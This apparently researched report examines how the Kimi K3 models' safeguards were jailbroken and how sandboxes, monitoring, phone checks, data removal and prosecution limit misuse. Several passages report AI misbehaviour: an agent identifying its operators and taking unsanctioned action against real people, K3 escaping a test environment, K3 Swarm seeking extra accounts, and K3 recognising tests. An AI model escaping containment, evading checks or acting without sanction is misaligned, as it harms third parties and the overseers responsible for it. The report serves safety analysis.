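Mindgard believed that a jailbroken K2.6 could let hackers run code on Moonshot's computers, connect to the internet and perhaps use Kimi to launch cyber-attacks, bdnews24.com reported. Agents normally run code, so this is not necessarily a break-in. On a modest reading, an attacker could use the computer that Moonshot sets aside for the agent to attack somebody else. The victim would see traffic from Moonshot's machines, which would help hide the attacker, and Moonshot would pay for the computing.

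It would be more serious if the code could escape its closed-off environment and reach Moonshot's internal systems or other customers. Mindgard's claim, as bdnews24.com relayed it, does not go that far. The claim is also a belief about what hackers could do rather than a demonstration, and there is no report of anyone attacking a third party this way. If the code stayed inside its environment, criminals would mainly gain concealment and free computing, since they can already rent servers. Moonshot would still have good reason to take the claim seriously because the computers are its own.

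An agent in a sandbox with no internet connection can't attack outside targets, but it can't do online research either. If Moonshot allows the connection, the sandbox may protect Moonshot while leaving everyone else exposed. A company can reduce that risk by letting the agent reach only certain sites, though this makes the agent less useful.

Sandboxes are also hard to build well. In April 2026 AISI described putting OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in one. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. AISI later disclosed that during a routine test of hacking ability, AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In October it published an update on its security changes and the work that remained. AISI specialises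 in testing dangerous models, so an ordinary business would probably find isolation at least as difficult. In August a US security firm said K3 had escaped a test environment, as The Straits Times (2026) reported in *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns*. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) describes the dispute that followed over the model's safeguards and the environment's setup.

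### Monitoring

Monitoring means that people or software watch what an agent does and can step in. It can catch what permissions miss, because a series of actions may reveal a purpose that no single action does. As summarised by TechInformed, the National Cyber Security Centre's guidance recommends deciding, before an agent is connected to real data or infrastructure, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. The last of these is easy to neglect, but a warning is of little use if nobody on duty has the authority to switch the agent off.

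Anthropic's September report on misuse shows what monitoring can achieve, since the company could describe only misuse it had noticed. But catching some users evidently doesn't stop others from trying the same thing. The New York Times reported that some of the cases resembled earlier disclosures by AI companies, including activity by suspected Chinese and Iranian government-linked actors.

Monitoring can also be too slow. If a reviewer reads a conversation the next day, the user already has the answer, and an agent may already have acted. Automatic monitoring is faster, but it has to let many harmless oddities through to avoid constantly interrupting legitimate work.

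Nothing in the press accounts suggests that Moonshot noticed Mindgard's tests as they happened. This is weak evidence that its monitoring missed them, because Moonshot may have noticed and said nothing, or its software may have blocked some attempts that Mindgard had no reason to publicise.

### Account checks and the phone number

Account checks restrict who can use a service and how many accounts one person can open, often by sending a code to a mobile phone. Kimi's *Mobile Number and Profile Management* says that a customer changing numbers must enter codes sent to both the old and new numbers, and that the new number must not already belong to another Kimi account. OpenAI's *How many times can I use the same phone number* says that people can use one number for verification up to three times. Rules like these make it harder to come back after a ban or open accounts in bulk.

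K3 Swarm reportedly ran into a phone check while trying to register another account and asked for human help. This safeguard was outside the model, and it stopped K3 Swarm from completing the registration alone. It did not depend on the model recognising that it was doing anything wrong, so jailbreaking the model would not have weakened it.

How worrying the episode is depends on what the user had asked for. An agent that gets stuck on a legitimate task ought to ask a person for help, and plenty of people have good reasons to open a second account. It would be more troubling if K3 Swarm had decided by itself that it needed another account, perhaps to get around a limit on its existing one. That would fit K3's "excessive proactiveness", but saying this happened would be a guess.

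The check confirms that somebody controls a phone, but it doesn't show what that person intends, and it can't stop someone who is willing to help the agent. It does keep a human involved, which helps with a system like Agent Swarm that can run hundreds of subagents, because a person who has to help with every account will slow them all down.

### Who controls the safeguards on a downloaded copy

Whoever runs a downloaded copy of Kimi decides its tool permissions, isolation, monitoring and account checks. A careful company can set up strong protection, perhaps stronger than Moonshot's, but a criminal with enough computing equipment can leave it all out.

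This makes safeguards at other companies more important. If an agent tries to open an email account, the provider's phone check works the same way whether Kimi is running on Moonshot's servers or on a criminal's. So do the defences on a network that the agent attacks. But these safeguards protect only against actions, not against a downloaded model explaining something dangerous to the person running it, so they are more relevant to malware and account abuse than to biological weapons.

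### How well K3 can attack computer systems

The danger from an agent also depends on its skill. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), assessed K3's ability to attack computer systems and published their results on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot released the weights.

One test was ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model known software flaws and measures how far the model gets towards a working exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw. Its 41 tasks use flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The highest level is arbitrary code execution, which means the attacker can run any code on the target. Models earn credit for partial progress, so K3 could score 32% without ever reaching that level.

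The other test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a corporate network of about 20 computers. UK AISI and CAISI estimated that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. They gave the model initial access to the network and allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write.

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
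| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | about 76% |
| Tasks with arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

The 76% comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, which gives the figures from the institutes' chart to one decimal place.

K3 was clearly behind the leading American models but ahead of GLM-5.2, which the institutes considered the most capable open-weight model for such attacks as of June. K3's average of 17 out of 32 steps slightly overstates how much of the work it completed because, as TechInformed pointed out, the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge.

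K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the most capable closed models had succeeded in six and seven out of ten. The one success shows that K3 can carry out the attack, but ten attempts are too few to estimate how reliably. The usual 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from below 1% to about 45%. The institutes concluded that K3 could autonomously attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" when someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

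A real company might be a harder target, because the simulation had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route to the goal that its designers had built in. K3 could therefore be noisy and careless without getting caught. But the token limit may have held K3 back. In separate work, AISI found that giving agents more computing power changes their measured capability, and a determined attacker might use more tokens than the institutes allowed.

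### Ability and willingness

The institutes' scores measure K3's ability, while Mindgard's finding is about willingness, meaning whether a user can get Kimi to help with something it ought to refuse. A model can be willing to help with an attack but bad at it, or very capable but hard to persuade, so neither set of tests can replace the other. For example, the institutes' scores don't measure whether K3 gives correct answers about sarin, and Mindgard's jailbreaks don't show how far K3 would get inside a company's network.

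The institutes also found that K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits or attack the simulated network. They do not mention using a jailbreak, so a user may not need one for cybersecurity tasks, at least when the request looks like a security test. Security professionals ask for this kind of work legitimately, so it is harder to say what K3 should have refused here than it is with a request for help with an assassination.

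The institutes tested the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off to measure their full ability, but the public versions have those safeguards on. An ordinary customer might therefore get less help with an attack from a stronger American model than from K3, despite the large gap in the table.

That gap may also be a poor guide to newer open-weight models. *The Decoder* suggested that Moonshot may have trained K3 largely on answers from Anthropic's Claude, which would contain little advanced hacking because Anthropic blocks such requests. This is speculative, and Moonshot may instead have given hacking less attention in training. Either way, developers can train models to be better at hacking, as Z.ai did when it trained GLM-5.3 on hacking tasks in controlled environments. By mid-August, GLM-5.3 trailed only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench in Z.ai's own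 comparison, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

This is faster progress than earlier tests would suggest. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent open-weight models performed about as well as closed ones released four to seven months before them. Z.ai's result is not directly comparable, because the company chose which models to include.

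Z.ai planned to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards, and to give access only to selected security partners during that time. This would screen users much more strictly than a phone number check, but only until Z.ai released the weights.

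## Is the weakness peculiar to Kimi, and can it be fixed?

Garraghan told Fox that his team had seen the same problems in American models, and he called them "a fundamental flaw in the technology". The story that WFMD republished names no American model and gives no figures, but other testers have jailbroken several American models, so he was right that Kimi is not alone. His claim of a "fundamental flaw" is harder to assess because its meaning is unclear. The evidence mostly supports him if he meant that a skilled person with enough time can probably jailbreak any current model, but it is against him if he meant that developers can do little about it.

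### Why trained refusals fail

To train a model to refuse, developers mostly give it harmful requests, reward it for declining and adjust its parameters until it declines most of the time. This training leaves most of the model's knowledge in place. For his August 2026 audit of K3, Agarwal gave the model 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology that has peaceful uses but could also help someone make a weapon. K3 got 88.9% of them right, compared with 85.0% for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

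The training examples also cover only a small share of the ways someone could phrase a request, so the model has to generalise to wording it has never seen, and it does so imperfectly. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found that Moonshot's newer K3.1 Pro gave harmful help on 0.3% of direct requests but on up to 99.4% when they manipulated it.

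A developer could train the model to refuse anything that looks faintly suspicious, but then it would also refuse to answer nurses asking about overdoses and programmers asking about security holes. Every developer has to accept some harmful answers or some needless refusals, and usually both. This tradeoff isn't specific to Moonshot or to China, so Kimi is probably not the only model with the problem.

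### How American models did

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, compared four American models in July 2026. It ran the same automated attacks on each, several hundred thousand prompts in all, and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a "universal jailbreak". FAR.AI defined this as a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area such as chemical weapons.

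*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that $58 was enough to get harmful information in every area from Grok 4.5, made by Elon Musk's AI company. Jailbreaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000.

That is a more than 200-fold difference between models built on broadly similar technology, so the technology alone is unlikely to determine how easily a model breaks. FAR.AI attributed the best results to more than a year of steady investment in several layers of defence. It also said every weakness it found involved a known class of attack for which a defence already exists.

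Still, $14,000 is not much money for a government or a well-funded group. It also covers only finding the jailbreak, which the finder can then share for free. FAR.AI assumed a low-effort attacker, and for some models expert knowledge increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

Claude Fable 5 also launched with a serious gap. The US government restricted the model in June, shortly after its release, because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reported that the government lifted the restrictions at the end of the month, once the jailbreak had a fix.

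Newer American models can also be jailbroken. The AI security company Gray Swan measures the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. In November, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* listed rates of 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, and 1.4% for chemical weapons for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. These rates are low, but an attacker can make many attempts. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from AISI, the British government's testers, similarly found that safeguards were improving but still had vulnerabilities.

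Newspapers have looked at American chatbots too. The New York Times published its transcripts in April, and The Wall Street Journal reported in July on ChatGPT's answers about biological weapons.

### The Anzen audit of K3

FAR.AI's comparison did not include Kimi, but Agarwal's audit for Anzen Research did. His audit is the most useful public evidence on how much of K3's caution comes from the model and how much from Moonshot's service. He tested K3 on that service, with its provider filter, and on another company's computers without a provider filter.

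One test mixed harmful prompts with harmless ones that sound dangerous. Without the filter, K3 declined 86.5% of the harmful prompts and 4% of the harmless ones. Through Moonshot's service, the figures were 98% and 70%.

The model by itself distinguished the two kinds of prompt fairly well, though it still answered about one harmful prompt in seven. With the filter, only one in fifty got through, but most of the harmless prompts failed too. Ordinary customers would see a needless refusal rate far below 70%, because the test uses harmless questions that are easy to mistake for harmful ones. Biologists might be refused more often, since Moonshot's service returned nothing for 93.1% of the multiple-choice biology questions, which resemble exam questions more than weapons instructions.

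Mindgard's result is a little puzzling because its testers probably used Moonshot's service in July and got advice on biological weapons, yet in August the same service was blocking exam questions. Moonshot may have tightened its filter in between, perhaps because of Mindgard's email. The jailbreak may have got past the filter as well as the model's training. Or Moonshot may have filtered its app differently from the programming interface, which Agarwal reached through OpenRouter. The audit can't show which explanation is right.

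Agarwal also tried a fixed set of 313 prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, scored so that lower is safer. K3 scored 0.048, about the same as GPT-4o (0.053) and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro (0.032), and well below Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.203). On this test K3 was no easier to jailbreak than the two American models. But a fixed set of prompts can't adapt after a refusal the way a human tester can. This set has also been public since 2024, so developers have had plenty of time to train their models on it.

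The audit also didn't isolate the filter's effect, because reasoning was on in the test of Moonshot's filtered service and off in the test without the filter. K3's score on an honesty test fell from 0.94 on Moonshot's service to 0.508 without the filter and reasoning, and a filter for dangerous content probably doesn't account for all of that drop. Some of the difference in refusals may therefore come from reasoning too. Testing the weights with reasoning on and no filter would have helped to separate the two effects.

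Agarwal sent single messages and gave K3 no tools, so his results are weak evidence about long conversations or agents. K3 also often recognised that it was being tested, and stated this explicitly in all 100 transcripts he checked by hand. Models may behave better than usual when they recognise a test. He concluded that any single headline figure for K3 is misleading.

### Whether the figures allow a ranking

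These results allow a rough ranking of the four American models that FAR.AI tested, at least against FAR.AI's own attacks, but they don't show where Kimi would rank. Agarwal compared K3 with two American models, but by August neither was among the best protected. Mindgard reported that it had succeeded but not how often, so its result can't be compared with Gray Swan's percentages. FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May, two months before it compared the American models, so that result doesn't help place Kimi either.

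The scores from UK AISI and CAISI don't help either, because they compare skill at hacking and not resistance to misuse.

K3's safeguards are probably weaker than those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They did not stop K3 from attempting any of the attacks in the government tests, and Mindgard needed at most eleven days to get past them. The comparison is only a guess, because Mindgard's jailbreak may have been much narrower than the universal kind that FAR.AI looked for. There is even less reason to think that K3's safeguards are weaker than those of Grok 4.5, which were broken for $58.

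### What open weights change

Kimi differs more clearly from ChatGPT and Claude in what its developer can do after someone finds a jailbreak. When Claude Fable 5 returned on 1 July, every user got the corrected version, because the model runs only on computers that Anthropic or its partners control. Moonshot can correct Kimi on its own service in the same way, but it can't correct the copies of K3 that people have already downloaded, and its provider filter and account bans don't apply to them.

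The owner can also change the model. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that other people can remove a model's safeguards once its weights are public. Agarwal thought the spread of K3's knowledge and further training by others were bigger risks than K3's behavior as Moonshot shipped it.

People with the equipment to run and modify K3 themselves can remove its safeguards, so they don't need a jailbreak and Mindgard's discovery changes very little for them. The discovery matters most for people who use Kimi through a hosted service, and Moonshot can still protect its own hosted service.

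Few people have that equipment, so the companies that host K3 for others have important control over its use. They can filter requests and ban customers just as Moonshot can, but they don't have to. Together, which hosted K3 for the unfiltered half of Agarwal's audit, evidently ran it without a filter like Moonshot's. Even if Moonshot produced a safer version of K3, each host would decide whether to install it.

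*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee et al., 2026) includes distributors, along with developers and governments, among those whose mistakes could contribute to an attack. That seems right for K3, since an attacker needs only one host that skips the filter.

### The case for openness

Open weights have benefits. The ones AISI lists are private hosting, adapting a model to a specific task, open collaboration and some kinds of safety research. A hospital, for example, could use a model on patient records without sending those records to another company. Agarwal's audit is an example of such safety research. He could test K3 without Moonshot's filter only because the weights were public, and outsiders can't run the same test on Claude or ChatGPT.

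Moonshot's main argument is that open models help with defence. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model*, the company said they let more organisations check and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. This argument is serious because a small company that can't afford security consultants could have a model search its code for security holes before a criminal does.

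But criminals can use the same model to look for holes in the same code. Openness helps security overall only if defenders find and fix the holes faster than attackers exploit them, and organisations with neglected old software are often slow to fix them.

The defensive argument is also much weaker for biological weapons. A software company can sometimes repair a flaw within days and send the repair to every customer, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer. Someone could consistently favour open models that are good at finding software flaws and still want developers to keep detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses out of them.

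### More refusal training and better filters

More refusal training is the obvious first remedy. It can fix the gaps that testers find, and its effects are part of the weights, so downloaded copies keep them unless the owner removes them. But it can't cover every way of making a request. Moonshot's reply to Mindgard about a "high refusal rate" suggests that the company had already trained Kimi to handle requests like those in its own tests.

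Provider filters can block a dangerous answer even after a jailbreak has gotten the model to write it. Agarwal's figures suggest that Moonshot's filter blocks a lot, including many harmless questions. A more precise filter would help, as would giving verified customers, such as university laboratories, answers that anonymous accounts can't get.

FAR.AI published its *Minimal Standard for Safeguards* with its comparison. The standard contains only defences that developers already use. If FAR.AI is right that existing defences are enough to close the gaps it found, Moonshot could make its own service much harder to jailbreak without inventing new ones. FAR.AI suggested that governments could require the AI systems they buy to meet the standard. That would give a company like Moonshot a commercial reason to comply, but only where governments are likely customers.

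### Removing dangerous material: Kimi K3.1 Pro

A third remedy is to keep dangerous material out of the training data so the model never learns it. This suits open-weight models best because it still works after someone downloads the weights. Someone who has the weights can fairly easily train the model to stop refusing, but giving it expertise it never had takes good data and more work.

Moonshot tried a version of this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched in October 2026. During development, the company noticed the model steadily getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot traced the improvement to two sources and made cuts in both. One was security-related text in the general training data. The other was security tasks in reinforcement learning, a stage in which the model practises tasks and gets rewards for success.

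It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software. For each flaw, the model had three attempts to write an exploit that would let an attacker run any code on the target. A version trained without the cuts succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks, the released version on 81%, and the original K3 on 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

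The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But without them K3.1 Pro would have gained 57 percentage points over K3, and they reduced that gain by fewer than ten points. The released model is still far better at hacking than the one Mindgard tested. Most of the skill probably comes from general programming ability, which Moonshot did not want to remove.

Moonshot may also have started too late to test the idea fully. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training. If so, K3.1 Pro inherited whatever hacking knowledge K3 had, and the cuts only limited what the further training added. Filtering the data before the first stage of training might do more, but a developer would have to train a new model from scratch to find out.

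AISI's December tests give a better idea of what the released model can do. On three new simulated networks, K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June and which AISI treats as the best closed model of that time. No open-weight model had reached that level before. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. Moonshot had made K3.1 Pro somewhat less able to attack computers, but the model still refused none of the hacking tasks.

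K3.1 Pro seems to meet Moonshot's stated aim of not pushing the limits of AI hacking with its open weights, since it only caught up with a closed model from June. But because that standard is relative, Moonshot can release models that are better at hacking as closed models improve, even though the hospitals and small businesses that could be attacked with them may be no better defended than before.

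One developer's restraint also achieves little if others don't follow. DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, according to Moonshot's own figures, so an attacker who wanted the strongest open model could have chosen a slightly better one. Moonshot did at least publish the scores with and without the cuts, so other developers can see roughly what the method achieves and how much hacking skill it leaves.

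The reports on K3.1 Pro do not link the cuts to Mindgard's findings. Mindgard first wrote to Moonshot three months before the launch, so its findings could have prompted the cuts, but so could the scrutiny K3 drew in August for escaping a test environment, or governments' growing worry about AI and hacking. The cuts concerned only hacking, so they would do little about the answers on biological weapons and assassinations that made the news.

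Removing data might work better for biological weapons than for hacking, because making a particular virus depends more on specific facts, and a model can be an excellent programmer without them. But those facts also matter to vaccine researchers, so a model without them would be less useful to them. An agent could also look up some of the missing facts, which would undo part of the benefit. The method would hardly work for assassinations, because planning one draws on ordinary knowledge about people, places and schedules, and no developer could remove that and still have a useful model.

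### Prosecuting people who misuse models

Garraghan and the academic Alan Woodward both want more effort to prosecute people who misuse AI. *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* reported that Woodward doubted international regulation would keep pace with the technology. Prosecution has the advantage that it doesn't rely on models refusing requests or hinder a student with an innocent question.

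The threat of prosecution probably works best on people with something to lose, such as criminals who write malware for money, although many of them live in countries that won't extradite them. It is a poor deterrent to someone who expects to die in an attack. Police can sometimes arrest a suspect beforehand, as they did in the Gujarat case, but they have to learn of the plan in time, because a trial after a biological weapon is released would come too late for the victims.

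Open weights also make it harder for prosecutors to get evidence. A company that hosts a model can keep records of suspicious conversations and give them to the police. Someone who runs Kimi on a private computer leaves no such records with Moonshot, so investigators would have to find that computer.
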